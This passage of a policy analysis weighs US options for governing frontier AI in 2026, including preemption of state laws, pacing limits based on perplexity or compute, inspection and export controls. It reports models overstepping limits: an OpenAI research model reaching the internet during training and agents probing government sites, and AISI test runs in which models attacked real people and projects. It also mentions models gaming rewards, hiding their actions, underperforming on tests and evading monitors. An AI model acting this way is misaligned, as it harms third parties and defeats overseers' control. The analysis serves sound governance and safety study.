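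Companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's law can end up shaping the model everyone uses. The burden is modest so far, because a company that can spend billions on training has the resources to report an incident to two states by different deadlines. The case for preemption would be much stronger if states began to require incompatible safety tests.

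Preempting state AI laws has become politically difficult. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In September 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations urged Senate leaders to set a federal minimum and let states go further. They cited the summer's AI incidents and warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

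The SAFE draft's sponsors make a similar case in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs calls their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", while Maloy wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. Democrats are also about to control Congress, so they have less reason to trade preemption for Republican votes.

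### The Congress of January 2027

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. The sponsors of S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act will have to introduce them again. In the next Congress, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and largely decide which bills get hearings and votes. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is the obvious candidate to lead it. In October she set out six principles for AI law (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

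They will still need Republican support. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

Senate talks in September show what a compromise might include. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. Republicans could well demand preemption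 again in exchange for their votes.

A new law might also take a long time to have much effect. If Trump signed the SAFE draft on 1 July 2027, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin until January 2029, when the next president takes office.

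## Proposals to limit the pace of development

Most bills in Congress would apply to a model once its developer is ready to use or sell it. Some people inside and outside the AI companies also want to limit how fast developers make their models more capable. Their main reason is that companies now use models to build the next ones, and a review before release does not cover that use. If each generation also shortens the wait for the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, safety researchers get less time with every step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September that he no longer thought spending more on preventing risks was enough. He wanted capabilities to grow more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

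### METR's estimate

The best outside evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate covers well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with checkable answers, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

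METR's main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

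METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this guess because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons and most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose that the redactions affected its findings, and it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

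The jump in Anthropic's rate of progress in late 2025 may have a less alarming explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, so its later jump could be the same one-off gain arriving a year later. If so, progress might continue at the faster pace without speeding up again, and the case for urgent limits would be weaker.

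Some evidence points to AI assistance. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the calculation.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from the doubling to what it implies about researchers. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside bigger training runs, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up:

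2² = 4 to 3² = 9

Cotra raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner at a faster pace. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times, although people are poor judges of their own productivity.

The evidence for the acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for its cause. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it, and on 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to say the same, based partly on what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe they posed was low.

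### Four proposals

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government can't enforce a limit without a way to measure it, so none of the proposals below could work until such tools exist.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and suggested three steps: outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, joint work by industry and democratic governments on the pace of AI, and talks with China while keeping export controls. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for a law on frontier developers, with five parts:

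- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the developers.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government would help to pace the frontier as a whole, with a power to block risky training.

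Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law.

The effect of the waiting period would depend on how often developers finish new models. Suppose a developer finishes a much stronger model every 120 days and immediately uses it to help build the next one. If work on the next model could not proceed without that help, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days and cut the pace by a third. A 90-day wait would cut it by 43 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, since engineers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Congress would also have to define "much stronger", or a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

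In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, company leaders Altman and Greg Brockman argue that AI companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They argue that even a perfectly well-intentioned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but that a company would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit.

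Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a way to define such limits. Companies would promise not to pass a certain score until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects current methods to work less well on stronger models.

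The SAFE AI Act draft would let federal officials limit growth in a model's capability or in the inputs to its development, of which computing power is the easiest to count. Most of the draft's measures would not begin for 18 months. If Anthropic kept up the pace METR estimated, it would make three years of progress at the old rate in that time.

### Perplexity

Pachocki's proposed measure is perplexity. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. To measure how well it has learned, a researcher takes a text the model has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Then:

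perplexity = e^(average of −ln(probability) per token)

Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a very short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08, with an average of 1.39:

e^1.39 ≈ 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the exponent, here 1.39, and call it log-perplexity or pretraining loss. A lower figure means a better model.

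In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. A limit on perplexity could therefore cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about two), measured on OpenAI's own code.

OpenAI also published the scores of 13 of its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). OpenAI would have needed more than two years at the old rate to reach a limit 0.05 below its latest score, but would need only about four months at the new one. That is very little time to agree on a safety milestone and meet it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change is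 partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of test text.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that using loss as a limit has three drawbacks.

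Loss ignores what happens after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for good results, to teach it to write software or solve scientific problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) also lists Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models:

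| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit on pretraining loss set just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress until late 2025. A regulator who looked only at loss would have worried most about GPT-4.5, although o3 scored well above it on the index.

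Developers can also change a model's perplexity without changing its abilities much. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, according to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Two models could each give the next word a probability of 1/4. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits the word into two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, its perplexity is 2, though it predicted the word no better. Measuring perplexity per character instead of per token solves this problem, but it doesn't stop deliberate cheating. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable.

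Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn to earn them in ways its developer did not intend, including by hiding what it is doing.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a cap would leave untouched. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year on a general capability index, while the best open-weight models overall gained 13.3:

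6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52 per cent

If closed models behave like open ones, a perplexity cap could at most halve the rate of progress. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because companies would have more reason to improve everything the cap left out. Still, halving the pace would be a large change, and Kaplan's objections apply much more strongly to perplexity as the only limit than as one of several. Pachocki himself proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would also track overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

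### Compute and test scores

The main alternatives have different blind spots.

| Measure | When officials could know it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Methods that get more from the same compute |
| Perplexity | During and after pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning and from tools |
| Test scores | Once a version of the model can take the tests | Abilities that nobody tests or that a model hides |

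A compute limit is the easiest to enforce, since officials can count chips and running time. But if better methods double what a developer gets from each operation, the developer can stay under the limit and still build a model as strong as one that used to take twice the compute. Epoch AI adds that different kinds of training give different gains for the same compute, so two models trained with the same total can differ greatly in capability. A limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does better here because it reflects efficiency gains in pretraining however the developer achieved them.

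Test scores come closest to measuring what officials care about, and they include the gains from reinforcement learning. But they are available only after training, when a developer whose model is over the limit already has the model and may be tempted to keep using it. Developers can also train on questions like those in the tests, or have a model do badly on purpose. It is unclear what a speed limit of, for example, ten index points a year would mean for safety, since nobody knows which scores correspond to which dangerous abilities.

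### Checking compliance

METR's work at Anthropic was a small trial of inspection. At the same staffing level, covering five companies year-round would take about 13 people, a fraction of the number needed to test every frontier model. But METR was there by invitation and did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Federal inspectors would need a legal right to enter, see the records and report to officials without the company's consent. They could share trade secrets with the government without making them public. Congress could begin now by demanding METR's unredacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

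Inspectors could check perplexity by collecting new text after training ended, keeping it secret and running the model on it themselves. The company would have to save a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and inspectors would need training records to confirm that the copy was genuine. Inspectors could enforce Amodei's waiting period by checking computer logs to see which models the engineers and their automated agents were using.

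Small experiments would be much harder to police than large training runs. Researchers often find more efficient methods in short runs far below any legal threshold and then apply them to a large model. A limit on large training runs would not restrict this work, and a company subject to it could use its spare chips to do more small experiments. When the limit ended, the company might make a large, sudden advance.

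A limit on the pace of development would also be largely unenforceable for open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep training it, and Ivanov's results suggest that much of the improvement would not show up in pretraining loss.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, usually by burdening smaller competitors. Sacks also argues that companies don't need permission to slow down.

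Amodei's commercial position gives people reason to be suspicious of his call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but objects to letting Amodei design it, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when he made the call. Large companies can also afford audits and resident inspectors more easily than new companies can.

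The form of a limit determines whether it would protect the leading company. Letting every company improve by the same amount each year keeps the leader in front for as long as the rule lasts, while a fixed ceiling stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. The SAFE draft's limits on growth could therefore entrench Anthropic's or OpenAI's lead, while Pachocki's common limits would tend to erode it. Amodei's waiting period would most disadvantage the company with the strongest new model. Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting companies far behind the frontier and having officials set the limits.

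The companies reply to Sacks that no firm can slow down alone. If Anthropic stopped for three months, its customers could move to OpenAI or Google, and someone else would still build the most dangerous model at about the same time. This is a real problem, but it doesn't excuse inaction. A company that is three months ahead can spend up to three months on caution without falling behind, and Amodei says Anthropic has at times given up substantial parts of its lead. An outsider could reasonably judge the companies' sincerity by how much of a lead they are willing to give up before a law requires it.

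Sacks is right that a single company can slow down without the federal government's help, but several companies acting together may well need it, because competitors that agreed to delay their models would risk breaking antitrust law. This is a bigger problem for OpenAI's proposal for common limits than for Amodei's, because Amodei asks for a statute.

### Losing ground to China

A federal limit would not bind Chinese developers, and a long American slowdown could let them catch up. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. If American and Chinese developers were progressing at the same speed and the Americans halved theirs, the Chinese would close that gap in 16 months.

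The result changes if American companies have already doubled their speed. A limit that returned them to the old pace would stop the gap from growing but wouldn't close it, as long as Chinese developers didn't speed up. Chinese developers also have far less computing power, and those that train on the answers of American models would have weaker models to copy. These points support a modest limit combined with export controls, which is roughly Amodei's position, but not a long halt or a limit that stayed in place whatever Chinese developers did.

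Amodei also wants an understanding with China, and has welcomed a White House agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A shared limit would require much more, because each government would have to verify what the other's companies were training in data centres that both regard as strategic assets. Reinforcement learning and small experiments would be even harder to detect from abroad than from inside the company.

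## Which instrument suits which risk

A limit on the pace of development mainly addresses the danger that companies will lose control of the models they use to build new ones. It would do little to stop a criminal from misusing a model already on the market, or a spy from copying its weights. These dangers arise at different stages, and most federal instruments work at only one stage. Chip controls suit the rivalry with China fairly well, but no binding federal rule requires a company to keep a model under control while training it.

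### Five risks

| Risk | Where it arises | Federal instrument that acts there | What slips past |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state gains capability | Chips and training, and later hosted access | Export controls on chips and on chips for rent | Smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips, distillation |
| Theft of weights | From the first useful version of a model | Security conditions in contracts, if agencies write them; prosecution afterwards | Developers without such contracts, insiders |
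| Criminal or terrorist misuse | After release | Voluntary review (hacking only); prosecution afterwards | Biological dangers, developers that skip the review |
| Loss of control inside the company | Training and internal deployment | Nothing binding on safety; the Accord's promises and legal demands for information | Any danger the company misses or tolerates |
| Misuse of open-weight models | From publication | Nothing that reliably stops publication | Foreign models, copies already downloaded |

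Chip controls work much better against a rival state than against a terrorist group. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, attributes this to the difference between competing at the frontier and reaching a fixed level of capability. A country that wants to compete at the frontier needs an enormous, ever-larger cluster of chips, while a terrorist needs only a model good enough for one purpose, and such a model gets cheaper to train every year.

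Suppose the first model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus takes 10^26 operations to train, and better methods then cut that figure by two thirds each year. After four years, training an equally dangerous model would take:

10^26 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24

At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 700 H100s could do this in under eight weeks. The November rule on rented computing would not apply to so few chips, even if the customer were Chinese. The new model would also be far below the usual compute threshold.

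### Theft, biology and open weights

A review before release comes too late to prevent theft, because a thief can copy the weights while the developer is still testing them. Export law also does little to prevent it, because a spy will ignore a rule that requires a licence to send weights abroad, and the rule doesn't make the developer improve its security. So BIS gave up little protection against theft when it dropped its control on model weights in November. A purchase condition could require better security, but only from companies that want federal contracts. To cover the rest, Congress would have to set a security standard for every developer whose weights a foreign intelligence service would want.

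The government can intervene at other points to prevent biological misuse, which looks like the worst gap in the June order because the NSA's threshold covers only hacking. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a method. A company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order whether the customer learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. The government could require scientists it funds to buy only from companies that screen their orders.

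Hackers need no comparable supplies, so defenders depend more on finding software flaws first. This is a good reason to give defenders early access to a model that is strong at hacking. A few weeks may be enough to patch important software, but not to develop and stockpile a vaccine. For biology, officials would need much earlier warning, and developers would have to keep blocking dangerous answers while the country prepared.

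Developers can't block answers from a model that runs on someone else's hardware, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* notes. One partial remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models without much damage to their other abilities, but that further training might undo it. The federal government could make such filtering a condition of research grants, but it couldn't impose that condition on a Chinese developer, so for foreign open-weight models it has to rely mostly on defences.

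### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training, despite the company's restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in response. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

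No federal instrument required OpenAI to prevent the incident. The NSA's review is voluntary, and it measures a model's hacking ability rather than how well the developer contains it. BIS could have argued that foreign engineers needed licences to work with the weights, but barring them from that work would not have strengthened the containment. The White House accord covers training, but the companies signed it nine days into the pause.

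The closest fit was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which was in force until the end of September. The President could have used it, as Biden did, to make OpenAI report how it secured its training runs. Officials might then have spotted a weakness in the internet restrictions, but they could not have used section 705 to order OpenAI to fix it.

The bills in Congress would have helped only a little. The draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a model before employees use it, but this model was still in training. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development, but only over an imminent catastrophic risk, and limited internet access would probably not qualify.

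OpenAI itself proposed a rule better suited to the problem in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause. Developers would have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that safety cases are hard to make rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

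Paperwork and tests would also have to continue after a model goes into use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave a few employees access in July to a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after they saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. Government evaluators with similar tests might have missed the same failures. An inspector with a legal right to see records of internal use would have had a better chance of finding them.

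People who trust companies to restrain themselves can fairly point out that OpenAI paused training of its latest models without a government order. That same week, Trump said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In November, OpenAI also let four outside organisations begin assessments inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

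But OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* observes that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. A less careful company could have kept training, and the government would have had no clear power to stop it.

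### The British test in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts ten such runs out of 122. Nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, including one that attacked a real software project, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' hacking filters, so the public could not have used these versions.

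Most of the American instruments would not have applied, because a foreign government was running the test. Export law is the exception. If Commerce had not withdrawn its June order, its reading of the law would have required Anthropic to get a licence before AISI's staff could use Mythos 5.

Export law could therefore have prevented the attack, but only by accident. CAISI could still have run the same test with American staff, and the model would have been just as dangerous to the software project. The order would also have denied access to the people who discovered and publicly reported the behaviour. Commerce could have granted a licence on condition that AISI restrict internet access, but it would have needed to foresee the problem, and evaluators commonly ran tests without such a restriction at the time.

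A shared standard for keeping tests contained would have dealt with the danger more directly. CAISI and AISI already test models together and could write one. Developers could insist on it, because AISI needs their cooperation to switch off the filters. Under the SAFE draft's liability rule, a victim might have had a claim against Anthropic, although a court would have had to consider AISI's part in the incident. AISI found no resulting harm, so there would probably have been little to claim.

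Ordinary precautions limited the damage. The project's maintainer reviewed and rejected the malicious code, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour. The same day, AISI cut off access to the models and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. This gives some support to relying on better defences, but AISI warns that in several cases the attack failed only because a person was paying attention.

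### Four schools of thought

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for denying access. It proposes that governments treat AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that identify each chip and its recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they should. Developers would protect their model weights and block harmful requests.

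"Superintelligence Strategy" aims its plan to deny access at terrorists and small "pariah" states, not at China. It predicts that the great powers will deter each other because each could sabotage any rival project that threatened to give its owner overwhelming power, a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Spies and soldiers, not BIS, would be responsible for that deterrence. Denying advanced chips to China therefore needs a separate justification, such as Amodei's argument for preserving an American lead.

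Hendrycks and his co-authors support controlling chips by citing a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. But the computing power needed for a given ability can still fall. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. A government trying to keep a dangerous AI capability scarce indefinitely would likewise have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success.

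Toner's alternative is to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. After a frontier model first shows such a capability, it takes time for criminals to get an equally capable model. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer, and defenders could use it to patch software, improve disease monitoring and stockpile protective equipment. She supports modest delays to release because they lengthen the buffer. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

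The review under Trump's June order is the federal instrument closest to Toner's idea, because it lets trusted partners repair their systems before a model's general release. If a dangerous hacking ability took eight months to reach open-weight models, which matches CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek's lag, a 30-day government review would use about an eighth of that buffer, and officials would need to bring in partners quickly. In some cases there may be no buffer. Anthropic says Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws that alarmed officials in June. Toner acknowledges that very fast progress could leave too little time, and she does not apply her argument to loss of control.

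*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. Its sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Such a law could address dangers that don't come from any one model. For example, a company might fail to protect a research secret that a foreign state could use to build its own powerful model. A company might also own a capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

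A spending threshold also doesn't discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities, as a rule that applies only once they find one would. The June order has a version of this problem, since a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to ask for the NSA's decision. A spending threshold would also fully cover a big laboratory with no products, unlike the July FRONTIER Act. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but regulators in other industries already treat related companies as one.

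Regulating large companies suits the risks of theft and loss of control better than the other approaches, because inspectors could examine security, training and internal use together. It stops working well when smaller firms can build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they "do not have any very good answer" for that case, though they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

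*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a separate species with its own ambitions. They favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over tight control of development. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recall earlier tools that found software flaws far faster than people could. Anyone could download the tools, but defenders coped, and security teams used them to fix their own programs. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids.

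The essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers emerge in ways even its developers can't predict, and could justify keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions gain a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up. To gain more time, officials would have to restrict open weights as well, and perhaps researchers' movements. But they accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, so their view on misuse is not far from Toner's.

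Kapoor and Narayanan wrote before the summer's incidents, which are a harder problem for their argument. They expect gradual change partly because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. But an AI company can use its newest model the day training finishes, so this delay gives little protection against loss of control inside the company. Good defences at Hugging Face or a government website may limit the harm from an escaped model, but they don't make its developer contain the next one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is more promising for getting developers to do that. Kapoor and Narayanan also support transparency and audits, which would be a reasonable place to start.

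### Does nationality make export law a poor safety instrument?

Critics of the June export order can argue that it based access on nationality when the danger did not depend on it. A British hospital's security team would have lost access to Fable 5, while an American criminal could have kept using it. The same problem applies to most of the five risks. An employee who steals weights may be a citizen, a terrorist may live in the United States, and a model that escapes its developer's control has no nationality. Rival governments also face some of the same dangers. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts consider whether their countries could work together to keep terrorists and criminals from misusing AI.

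The objection is much weaker for chip controls. If the aim is to slow China's military and its AI industry, a buyer's location and ownership are relevant, though imperfect, evidence of where the computing power will go. Officials have not always made that aim clear. Toner told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little agreement" about the goal of export controls, partly because politicians could support anything that hurt China without saying how they would measure success. A rule should be judged against its purpose, such as by the size of the lead it is meant to preserve or the number and severity of the attacks it is meant to prevent.

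In June the nationality test also failed in practice, because Anthropic had to shut out Americans too. If Fable 5 was as dangerous as officials feared, this made the order more effective, since it also kept the model from criminals in the United States. But Commerce could not have counted on that result, because a company with reliable identity checks would have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to attack a power station.

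The government's best reply is that export law was the only power it could use within days. Lutnick's letter arrived three days after the models' release, and Anthropic complied that evening. The review under the June order was voluntary and not yet ready. The FTC would have had to persuade a judge that consumer law covered the danger, and a new statute would have taken months or years. Officials could ask for restraint, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later that month, but David Sacks said Anthropic had already refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5. If he is right and the danger was real, only a compulsory order would have worked.

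But Anthropic disputed that the danger was serious. A fast power is valuable in an emergency, but it also lets officials act before anyone has checked their evidence. Using it often could reduce safety. A company whose researchers find a flaw in a competitor's model, as Amazon's did, might hesitate to report it if doing so would probably shut the model down worldwide. Foreign testers such as AISI might lose access when their work was most useful.

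The need for speed therefore justifies export law as a stopgap at most, and only where a company can still switch off access. It doesn't justify the nationality test, which didn't make the order faster. Congress could give the Commerce Secretary an equally fast power to suspend a model for everyone, as the July FRONTIER Act would. It could also require the Secretary to show evidence of the danger instead of identifying a foreigner who might be involved.
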